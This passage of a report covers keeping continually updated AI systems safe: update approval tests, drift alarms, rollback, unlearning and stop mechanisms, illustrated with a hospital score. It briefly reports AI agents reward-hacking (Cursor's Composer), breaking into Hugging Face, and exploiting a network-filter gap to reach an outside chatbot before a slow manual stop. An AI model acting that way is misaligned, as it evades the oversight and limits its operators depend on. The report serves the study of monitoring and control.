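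Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models, mostly small classifiers but also language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Those that differed more needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled cases regardless of disagreement. In the main experiment, the method raised no false alarms and caught 98.6% of updates that lost at least 2 points.

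Before they know the outcome, staff must decide which cases to label. If they add cases because a user complained, the guarantee no longer holds. The method also works only when answers are clearly right or wrong, so it does not cover open-ended conversation.

For the hospital, a tolerance of 1 point on overall accuracy allows 20 extra errors among 2,000 monthly records. All 20 could be deteriorating patients whom the incumbent would have caught, which would lower detection from 80% to 60%. To protect detection without labels, the hospital would have to count the patients whom the incumbent flags and the candidate doesn't. With 100 deteriorating patients a month, a 2-point margin on detection allows only two such patients.

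Balachandran also extends the method to a series of updates, giving the $r$-th update a share of the budget proportional to $1/r^2$, and argues that this rules out bio-creep. But the extension only makes it unlikely that any update will lose more performance than its stated tolerance. Each candidate is compared with the version before it, so the permitted losses can still accumulate.

### Checking that a change stayed within its declared scope

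A test based on disagreement between the old and new models suits updates that should change almost nothing. It is less useful for an update meant to change a lot in one area, such as one that adds medical knowledge to a general assistant. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measure whether such an update also changes answers elsewhere. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of input the update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can change it later without being noticed. The leakage is the share of decisions that change outside the declared area. Measuring it requires both models' answers but no labels.

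Usama and Qadir tested language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. Training a 7-billion-weight model on medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its answers in other fields. In those other fields, 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary test would have shown only a small improvement.

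Another update taught the model to file science and technology news under business. The update also changed 21.8% of other decisions, partly because business was always option C and science and technology was always option D, so the model learned to choose C over D in unrelated questions too. Shuffling the options during training reduced this figure to 7.9%.

The most effective remedy was a distance penalty computed on unlabelled questions in the same format as those the system would meet in use. It reduced leakage to 1.1% for the news update and 1.4% for the medical one. A few hundred to a few thousand questions were typically enough to show that leakage from updates trained this way was below 5%. With the penalty, however, the smaller model lost part of its already small medical gain. Other remedies often left too much leakage or removed the intended change. For example, a method from Yan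 and colleagues keeps the model close to its old correct answers on the training questions. It controlled leakage only when applied so strongly that it nearly erased the news rule.

Over a series of updates, the total change outside all the declared areas can't exceed the sum of the leaks from each update. After four ordinary updates in a row, 19.0% of the 7-billion-weight model's decisions outside every declared area had changed. With the penalty, the figure was 4.3%.

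Leakage includes improvements as well as damage, so a low figure means that an update stayed within the area its developer declared. The organisation still needs to test accuracy inside that area. The method also fails for open-ended chat, because processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's replies, and no update could show leakage below that level of noise. A supplier could use this approach for a model that sorts claims or picks diagnoses, but not for the kind of behaviour that went wrong in GPT-4o.

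### Guarantees for a lifetime of updates

Two other 2026 methods limit errors over a system's whole life. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies AI agents that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a generic drug delivers as much of its active substance as the original. The error it aims to limit is approving a drug that doesn't. Before each new version of the agent goes into use, software generates fresh artificial studies in which approval would be wrong and counts how often the version approves. The version goes into use only if the upper limit of its estimated error rate is low enough in every kind of study.

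The budget follows the $6/(\pi^2 r^2)$ schedule and allows at most a 0.5% chance of ever deploying a version that exceeds the permitted rate. Because the software creates new data after each version is final, nobody can tune a version to the test. In the experiments, a language model proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. With no checks, the agent's error rate reached 9.8%, against a target of 5%. Testing every version on the same set of studies let a version above the target through in 20% of runs. With the new method, the rate never exceeded 4.5%, and the agent kept 82% of the statistical power that an ideal selection of updates would have given.

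A second experiment involved launching features in a shopping app. The model proposed checking the data every day, which would have raised the rate of false launches to 17%, and the method rejected the proposal. The model then produced a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence, and this rule passed.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) deals with control systems such as robots, where even trying out a candidate controller may be dangerous. Its method, Dejavu, uses records of the current controller's behaviour to estimate how much harm a candidate would cause, giving more weight to episodes in which the current controller acted as the candidate would have. The candidate takes over only if an upper bound on its expected harm is below a fixed ceiling. Because the ceiling stays the same from one update to the next, tolerated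 losses can't accumulate.

Dejavu divides its error budget among tests using the $1/(r(r+1))$ schedule, but when a candidate passes, it reuses that test's share for the next test. It can do this because a correct pass uses none of the share, and the budget already accounts for an incorrect one. During a long run of passes, the level for each test settles near 65% of the total budget instead of shrinking towards zero. In three simulated tasks, Dejavu stayed within its safety limits and earned more reward than the other safe methods. It needs a safe controller to start from and a candidate that behaves similarly enough for the old records to be informative.

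The hospital could adopt Dejavu's fixed ceiling more easily than Sun and colleagues' artificial studies. Nobody can simulate realistic ward patients as confidently as a statistician can generate data in which two drugs are known to differ. If the simulated patients were unrealistic, good results on them would be little evidence that the score works on real patients.

### When the population shifts

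All these guarantees assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, but drift is the main reason for updating predictive models. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when the ranking of two versions changes over time, so that a candidate is worse on average but better at certain moments. Their strict policy approved bad candidates during those moments, and final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. When performance varied but the ranking stayed the same, the policy worked as intended.

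The newer methods have similar limits. Balachandran's intervals should miss the true value at most 5% of the time, but under sudden artificial shifts they missed a moving average of it in 15.9% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced the miss rate to 6.5%, but each restart discards evidence. Sun and colleagues guarantee results only for the kinds of study they simulate. The error rate exceeded 5% in 24 of 690 other scenarios, though it never exceeded 5.8%. Tangri and Calliess assume that the environment does not change.

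Usama and Qadir can at least state that the share of all decisions that leak will grow by at most a factor of $w$ if no kind of input outside the declared area becomes more than $w$ times as common. For example, a share of 2% could rise to 6% if some kinds of question tripled in a flu season. The organisation has to guess $w$ in advance, and inputs that never appeared before have no finite $w$.

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) instead lets the approval policy adapt. The method runs a range of policies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that would have done well so far. It can also abstain, which for the hospital would mean showing no score and leaving nurses to their ordinary checks. The organisation sets a penalty for abstaining, and the average loss stays below that penalty plus a small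 margin, provided conditions change only gradually. In simulations and analyses of real data, the method approved updates quickly when conditions were stable and abstained more when they shifted sharply.

The guarantee covers an average over time, so it allows some bad months. It also requires correct outcomes for a random sample of patients in every period, which a hospital may not have if its alerts change those outcomes. The option to abstain is still worth copying, because most approval procedures offer a choice between the current model and the candidate, and after a large enough shift neither may be fit for use.

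A cheaper precaution is to keep the original version and the best approved one running in shadow mode alongside the one in use. The hospital can then compare each candidate with all of them on the same recent patients, instead of relying on a ranking from two years ago.

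## Detecting harmful change in use

A version that passed every release test can start to fail a month later because the patients, the equipment or the nurses' habits have changed. The hospital can monitor six kinds of evidence for signs of such failures.

| Signal | What the hospital could watch | How soon it arrives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, pulse readings, missing values | Minutes to a day | Many shifts are harmless, and some harm leaves no trace here |
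| Outputs | The share of patients flagged | Minutes to a day | The same share can hide a change in which patients the score flags |
| User behaviour | How often nurses dismiss alerts | Hours to days | Busy nurses also dismiss good alerts |
| Complaints | Reports from ward staff | Days to weeks | Few people report, and they rarely know the cause |
| Outcomes | Deteriorating patients whom the score missed | Days for one patient, months for a reliable rate | Treatment changes the outcomes |
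| Results by group | Any of these by ward, age or equipment | Often later than the overall figure | Small numbers, and more chances of a false alarm |

The fastest signals are mostly the weakest evidence of harm. User behaviour is a useful compromise between speed and strength of evidence. Cursor's staff caught one of Composer's reward hacks by monitoring how often the model edited code.

### Why a shift in inputs is a weak alarm

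Financial firms commonly monitor inputs with the population stability index. It compares the share of cases in each category now, $q_i$, with the share at training, $p_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

A population stability index above 0.2 typically counts as a significant shift, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). If the share of the hospital's patients who are over 75 rises from 30% to 55%, the index is 0.26. This triggers an alarm even if the score works just as well for older patients. If a loose cable raises the share of missing pulse readings from 1% to 4%, the index is only 0.04, yet the score may miss most of the patients affected.

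Experiments show both kinds of error. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) fed damaged images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Of the types of damage they compared, only moving the digit within the image consistently hurt the network's accuracy, even though this change looks harmless to a person. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's performance fell although tests on its most important inputs detected no shift.

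Once a shift is known to be real and harmful, the right response still depends on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because people listen less, which may call for retraining the model. It may also drop because software failed to match some users to their records and filled in zeros, in which case engineers should repair the software.

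Two standard methods estimate a model's F1 score without knowing recent outcomes. One assumes that the population has changed, and the other assumes that the records are faulty. In tests, the first method was off by 0.01 when the population had changed and by 0.16 when the records were faulty. The second was off by 0.05 when the records were faulty and by 0.41 when the population had changed. When both had happened, each method did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same.

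They propose recreating the observed change in older data with known outcomes. The hospital could blank the same pulse readings in last year's records, rerun the score and count the extra misses. The hospital needs logs that show which readings went missing and why, but the check takes hours instead of months. An input alarm should therefore start an investigation rather than an automatic retraining.

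### An alarm that staff can check at any time

The most direct way to detect harmful change is to count the system's errors. Staff will want to check the count repeatedly, but with an ordinary statistical test, each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. When Podkopaev and Ramdas rechecked an ordinary confidence bound as data arrived, the bound's error rate soon exceeded the 10% it was designed for.

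Their solution is to subtract an allowance for chance, $w_t$, from the error rate measured so far, $\hat{R}_t$. The result is a lower bound on the true rate. The alarm sounds when that bound exceeds the accepted level $a$:

$$\hat{R}_t - w_t > a$$

The allowance must be wide enough that the bound holds across all checks together. The accepted level can be a fixed number, or the error rate on the original test set plus a tolerance. In the second case, staff also have to allow for uncertainty in the original measurement.

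For the hospital, an error is a deteriorating patient whom the score misses. The envelope requires the score to catch at least 78 of 100, so the accepted level is 22%. A simple allowance for monthly checks combines Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, with the shrinking error shares used for release tests. At check number $r$, after $n_r$ deteriorating patients, it is

$$w_r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_r)}{2n_r}} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \delta_r = 0.05 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

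The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the hospital continues. With 100 deteriorating patients a month, the rule works out as follows:

| Month | Patients so far | Allowance for chance | Misses that trigger the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13.2 points | 36 |
| 3 | 300 | 9.7 points | 96 |
| 6 | 600 | 7.7 points | 179 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 5.9 points | 336 |

If the miss rate rises from 20% to 30% when the count begins, the hospital can expect the alarm in the sixth month, after about 60 extra misses. If it rises to 40%, the alarm should come in the first month. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for a related method, whose expected delay is shorter when the harm is greater.

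Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer tighter bounds that also allow a check after every patient. With the simplest of these, a steady miss rate of 30% would typically trigger the alarm after about 400 patients instead of 600.

A period of good performance delays the alarm. If the score missed 20% of patients for six months before rising to 30%, the earlier months would hold down the running average, and the alarm would come about fourteen months after the rise. The hospital can avoid this by starting a new test every month and acting on the first alarm from any of them. It then loses the lifetime guarantee on false alarms, but if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the first false alarm comes after an average of at least 20 months.

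The count must also include patients whom treatment saved. In the raw records, the score appears to miss 33% of patients, so even a sound score would set off the alarm in about five months.

Testing groups of patients separately can detect a harmful change much sooner. Suppose a tenth of the deteriorating patients are on dialysis and the score starts to miss 60% of them, while still missing 20% of everyone else. The overall miss rate rises only to 24%, and the monthly rule would take about fourteen years to raise the alarm. A test on dialysis patients alone should raise it in the third month, even if the hospital divides the 5% among ten groups.

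### When the right answers come late or never

Many organisations learn about errors too late for this test to help. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* measured how delayed outcomes affected an alarm set to sound when precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, fell by more than 5%. With immediate outcomes, the alarm sounded shortly after the decline began. With a one-week delay, it sounded several steps later. With a delay of a month or a year, it never sounded. This is partly because the simulation lasted only 20 steps, and a month's delay took up 18 of them. But the simulation concerned mental-health outcomes, for which a year's delay is realistic.

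Operators often estimate a model's accuracy from its own confidence instead of measuring it directly. If a model is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about ten should be wrong. This works only while the confidence is accurate. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the model tends to stay confident, so the method typically overestimates its performance, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out.

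*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels guessed by a second model. Suppose the guessed labels imply that the hospital score is wrong for 15% of patients. On a small random sample that doctors have also checked, the guessed labels imply an error rate of 14% and the doctors' labels imply 18%. The method adds the 4-point difference to the original 15% and estimates 19%. A poor second model doesn't bias the estimate, but a better one leads to an earlier alarm.

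In tests by Zhang and colleagues, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. An image classifier's error rate passed the accepted level at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the accepted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the new method and 530 with true labels alone. These gains are modest, and the researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than the hospital's 5%.

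Methods that use no new labels need stronger assumptions. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies image models that adjust their weights to each batch of new images. Its alarm uses a model's uncertainty as a sign of error. The alarm assumes, roughly, that high uncertainty will not accompany many more correct answers than it did on the original data, and nobody can check this without labels.

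When Schirmer and colleagues severely corrupted the images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It did not go off on satellite photographs where the decline remained tolerable. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label. The alarm failed for models that adapt only their last layer, because uncertainty was a poor guide for them, but it worked once the researchers replaced uncertainty with another measure. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, this label-free approach raised no alarm, though that model was not adapting and Schirmer and colleagues had designed their calibration for models that do.

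*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models instead, and its guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data change. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found with two monitoring packages that larger batches generally help label-free tools detect a shift, but take longer to collect. Having doctors check a small random sample every week is safer for the hospital, because the sample can expose a mistaken assumption as well as a failing score.

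### When the model and its surroundings both move

Monitoring usually compares current performance with a baseline, but any baseline is hard to choose for a system that keeps learning. If the baseline moves, as last month's figure does, a gradual decline can go undetected, just as it can when each update is compared only with its predecessor. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar weakness in tests for any departure from earlier data, where the shifted data eventually become the "new normal" and the evidence of change can fade.

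A fixed baseline catches slow decline but goes out of date. It becomes too lenient once updates have improved the model, as in release tests. It can also become too strict. If the hospital opens a ward for sicker patients, the model may no longer be able to match the old figure, and the alarm would keep sounding whatever the developers did. Schirmer and colleagues use a fixed baseline, measuring each new version against the original model's error.

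The hospital can separate the two kinds of movement by keeping a fixed set of old cases and an unchanged copy of the original model. On the old cases, only a change in the model can alter the result. When the unchanged model scores new patients, only a change in the patients or their records can do so. Suppose the hospital finds these detection rates:

| | Old cases | This month's patients |
|---|---|---|
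| Original model | 80% | 72% |
| Current model | 79% | 76% |

Detection has fallen from 80% to 76% because patients have become harder to predict. The original model would catch only 72% of this month's patients, so the updates have recovered half of the loss, and restoring the original would lower detection further. If the original model still caught 80% of these patients, the drop to 76% would suggest that an update had done harm, and a rollback would make sense.

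Cases lose relevance as medicine changes, so the hospital should add a new fixed set every year or so and keep the old one for comparison. It also has to run both models through the live data system, because a laboratory copy with clean inputs would not reveal the loose cable.

### How Anthropic missed faults in Claude

Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows how hard it is to trace harm that affects only some users. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), three infrastructure faults, none involving retraining, lowered the quality of Claude's answers between early August and mid-September.

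The first began on 5 August, when software sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than others. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it took until 18 September to reach every platform.

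The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. The third began at about the same time, when new code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler error that sometimes discarded the most likely word. An earlier workaround had masked this error, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

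Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

An overall average could hardly have revealed the first fault in its early weeks. Only 0.8% of requests were misdirected, so even if every one had produced a useless answer, the average success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Comparing results by server type would have shown the fault much more clearly. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations, added tests for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live systems. It also promised better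 tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

A similar episode followed in 2026, this time in the software around the model. LeadDev lists three changes to Claude Code. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March, a fault began repeatedly erasing the agent's earlier reasoning during a session. On 16 April, a new system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the company had resolved all three by 20 April.

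InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, which again produced a confusing mix of complaints. The erasing fault passed code review and internal use because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*. It also reports that tests before release found no problem with the word limit, but tests after the complaints found a 3% drop in quality.

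In both years, user complaints prompted the investigation. Complaints would be more useful if they automatically included the model version, server type, prompt version and session length, because staff could compare these details with a dated list of recent changes.

### Who receives the alarm and what they can see

Organisations have few agreed methods for detecting harmful change in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, its infrastructure, its interaction with people, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. Infrastructure, the source of Anthropic's 2025 faults, received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers.

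Participants said they lacked trusted standards, performance baselines and reliable correct answers. They also described scattered logs and uncertainty about what to do when monitoring finds an anomaly, and one asked who can act on a finding. It is a serious gap wherever no one is responsible for responding to an alarm. The report records experts' views and does not measure how common each problem is.

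In the UK, the College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* advises each police force to appoint a product manager who watches for drift. If drift crosses a preset threshold, the force should have people review the system, retest and retrain it, and send it back to the force's ethics committee. Forces should also retest at regular intervals even when drift stays below the threshold, watch for suppliers' upgrades, and work out beforehand which other systems would be disrupted if they stopped this one.

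At the hospital, an alarm about missed patients should go to the safety officer on duty, who has authority to pause the score. The officer needs to see the size of the change and its uncertainty, the wards and patient groups affected, and a few cases. The same screen should list recent changes to the model, prompts, equipment and data feeds. Without access to cases, the officer would have the same problem as Anthropic's engineers, who knew that people were complaining but often could not examine what had gone wrong.

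Nurses need much less information about changes. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that telling users about every change would overload them, and that telling them nothing would leave them relying on an outdated sense of when to trust the system. They propose thresholds that determine which changes each group of users hears about. A doctor treating an emergency has no time to read release notes but needs to know that the score has become less reliable for dialysis patients.

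False alarms create a similar overload for the people who investigate them. Suppose the hospital runs 40 input checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, which produces about twelve false alarms a month. If two harmful changes a year each trigger one alarm, only about one alarm in 73 is real. Someone who has investigated dozens of false alarms will probably respond more slowly to the next alarm. The evidence in NIST's report is thin and concerns a related problem, alert fatigue among users. One workshop participant expected most people to ignore automatic feedback requests and the unhappy ones to answer, which would also distort the results.

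The hospital can collect input alarms in a daily summary for a data engineer and interrupt the safety officer only for signs of actual harm. It should record which alarms lead to action and redesign any check whose alarms never do. However, it may reasonably accept more false alarms from the check for missed patients. Raising that check's lifetime false-alarm chance from 5% to 20% would move the expected alarm for a 30% miss rate from the sixth month to the fourth, and about 20 fewer patients would be missed.

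## Halting, undoing and correcting what was learned

When an alarm about missed patients reaches the hospital's safety officer, the officer can pause the score, but other interventions range from holding back a batch of records to permanently taking the system off the wards. The milder interventions mostly stop a fault from spreading, while undoing what a model has already learned is harder.

### Ways to stop, from mild to severe

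| Action | What would justify it | Who needs authority | Cost if it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop collecting data | A faulty feed, or records the hospital had no right to use | The data engineer on duty | A gap in the records that nobody can fill later |
| Stop learning but keep serving | Suspect labels, rewards or training data | Any engineer on duty | The model ages a little |
| Block a release | A failed test, or a reviewer's doubts | The named approver | Patients wait longer for a better version |
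| Restore an earlier version | Signs that a recent update did harm | The safety officer, with an engineer | The ward loses the update's benefits |
| Switch to a simple fallback | No saved version looks trustworthy | The safety officer | More missed patients |
| Withdraw the system | Harm that persists across versions, or no legal basis for the system | Senior clinicians and managers, or a regulator | Nurses lose the tool for months and may not trust it again |

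Stopping collection can do lasting harm, because a missing month leaves a gap in the hospital's training window for three years. Unless the hospital has no right to the records, it should send a suspect feed to a separate store and decide later whether to use it. Stopping the learning for a month or two will rarely matter, since in Williams and colleagues' bed forecasts, retraining every three months worked no better than retraining every six.

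The choice between the score and a fallback depends on how likely it is that the score has failed. Suppose the fallback is a fixed points system, like the National Early Warning Score in British hospitals, and catches 65 of 100 deteriorating patients. The learned score catches 80 when it is sound and 40 when it has failed. If $p$ is the chance that it has failed, switching catches more patients when

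$$0.80\,(1-p) + 0.40\,p < 0.65, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.375$$

The officer should therefore switch to the fallback well before being sure the score has failed. Without a fallback, even the failed score would help staff catch more patients than no score would, unless nurses had started checking patients less often because their scores were low. To be able to withdraw its score, a hospital has to keep the fallback running and keep nurses practiced in using it.

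Restarting a system should require more evidence than stopping it. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's security tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused model use in its research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The stricter standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues.

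OpenAI has also held back a release, a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review to move from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

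### How long a stop takes

The time that a fault stays active has three parts:

$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}}$$

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs found a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI said the failed stop left people confused about whether the run should have ended (quoted in NDTV, *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*).

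In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Every research job has an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the check in that software because its researchers constantly rewrite the code for individual jobs, which makes that code a poor place for a safety mechanism. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system reuses stored permissions to cope with heavy traffic.

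This is one of the few published response times, but it applies to frontier research and training, and OpenAI has separate means of taking down its public products. It is also measured only from when the order arrives, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. In the September incident, detecting the problem and deciding what to do took most of the 162 minutes between the first query and the end of the run, so a faster switch alone would have helped little while staff were unsure whether to use it.

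Under a rule that OpenAI had announced in August, teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. With that rule and Control Room in place, the agent would have had about 43 minutes. The rule makes stopping the default, which suits research, where a wrong stop mostly wastes time and money. The extent of that waste at OpenAI is unclear because the company has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many of the resulting stops followed false alerts.

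If Control Room itself fails, it denies every request. In a hospital, this design would leave every ward without a score if the safety server crashed, so the hospital's software should switch to the fallback instead.

Lawmakers disagree about who should have the power to shut down the most capable models. One bill before the US Congress would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, while another would leave that power with the companies. Stan also reports doubts that any off switch is enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and their maker may not control all of those centres.

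### Restoring an earlier version

Jiang and colleagues would require a rollback to be ready before every release. This is sensible because nobody can save the old version's settings after the new one has overwritten them. The hospital or a chatbot company also has to save more than the weights.

| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | There is nothing to restore |
| Snapshot of the training data | Nobody can find the cause or retrain without it |
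| Preprocessing code | The old model receives temperatures in Fahrenheit and treats them as Celsius |
| Thresholds | The old model runs with an alert level chosen for the new one |
| Prompts | Instructions written to correct the new model's habits distort the old model's replies |
| Memory | Notes written by the faulty version go on steering the restored one |

A wrong threshold is easy to overlook. Suppose a new version gives slightly lower probabilities, so the hospital lowers the alert threshold from 10% to 9%. If staff later restore the old weights but leave the threshold at 9%, they will be running a combination that nobody has tested, and nurses will get alerts for patients whom the old version would not have flagged at 10%.

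A rollback at the hospital could go like this:

1. An engineer stops the learning, so that no new candidate appears during the repair.
2. The engineer sets aside all records that the fault may have affected.
3. The safety officer picks a version. In an emergency this is the last approved one, and otherwise the saved version that does best on recent patients.
4. The engineer restores the whole package, including preprocessing and thresholds.
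5. Software runs a few hundred stored inputs through the restored system and compares the results with those from its original release. Any difference means that something is missing.
6. Staff warn the nurses and the owners of connected systems.
7. Learning resumes only after someone has repaired or removed the bad records.

A chatbot's replies vary at random, so the check in step 5 has to compare many replies to each question. Size also slows the process, and OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

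### When old weights do not bring back old behaviour

Skipping step 7 is probably the easiest way to make a rollback useless. If a faulty feed has recorded every pulse as zero for a day, that day's data stays in the three-year training window for 36 monthly retrainings. Staff could restore the old version on Friday, and retraining could bring the same fault back on Monday. At Cursor's pace of retraining, the fault could return within five hours.

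Other systems may also have changed to fit an updated model. Jiang and colleagues describe how an update to a general language model spreads to the industry models built on it, then to models for particular applications, and finally to the products that use them. Reversing the first update does not reverse the rest. A similar problem arises when one model trains another. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the results of an agent's actions. An agent can practise inside such a model and then work without it, but it may keep biases from the simulated experience, and correcting the model afterwards does not remove them.

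Finally, the patients may have changed. In the hospital's earlier comparison, going back to the original model would have lowered detection from 76% to 72%. Nurses who have learned which kinds of patients the new version tends to miss will also be watching the wrong patients for a while after the switch.

### Removing what a model learned from particular data

A rollback discards everything learned since the saved version, good and bad. Sometimes an organisation wants to remove only the influence of particular records, because they were false or a patient has withdrawn consent. This is called machine unlearning.

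The sure method is to delete the records and retrain the model from scratch. This takes the hospital almost no extra work, because it already trains each monthly version from scratch on the whole window, and the next version will simply leave out the deleted records. Retraining is much harder when each update starts from the previous weights, because every later version carries over what the first one learned. Repeating a large language model's original training for one person's request is not feasible.

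Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster exact method for removing a record's influence in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. Each record affects only one model, so to remove a record the developer retrains just that model, starting from a checkpoint saved before the record entered training. This made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, but only 1.36 times faster on a larger image task.

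Much of the saving disappears when requests accumulate. If $k$ people chosen at random ask for removal from a dataset in 20 parts, the expected share of models to retrain is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{20}\right)^k$$

This is 5% for one request, 64% for 20 requests and 95% for 60. Each model also trains on less data. The hospital's three years of records include about 3,600 deteriorating patients, so each of 20 models would train on only 180 of them.

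Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights instead. For simple models such as logistic regression, Guo and colleagues showed in 2020 that a single correction comes close to the result of retraining:

$$\theta_{\text{after}} \approx \theta + H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$ is the direction in which the error on the removed record $z$ grows fastest, and $H$ describes how sharply the total error on the remaining records curves around the current weights. Random noise added during the original training hides the small remaining difference from a model retrained without $z$, which gives a mathematical guarantee of removal. The guarantee does not hold for large neural networks, because their error has many low points and the correction may not lead to the one retraining would have reached. Developers typically train these networks to do badly on the unwanted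 material while keeping their performance on everything else.

Tests on language models suggest that these methods mostly hide knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, which they could not have guessed from the retraining. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of such models to four bits, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. A company could therefore undo its own unlearning by compressing the model for release.

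Filtering the data before training works better than treating the model afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models without texts about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, more than ten times as many as models treated after training.

These experiments on language models all concern whole subjects or sets of facts. A single patient's record has a weaker effect on a model, which is less dangerous but harder to test for. Approximate unlearning is a reasonable stopgap until the next full retraining, but an organisation that uses it should not tell a patient that their record no longer influences the model.

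### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, imposed this requirement on Cambridge Analytica in 2019, after the political consultancy had deceptively gathered Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithms or equations that came from the data, though the company had already collapsed.

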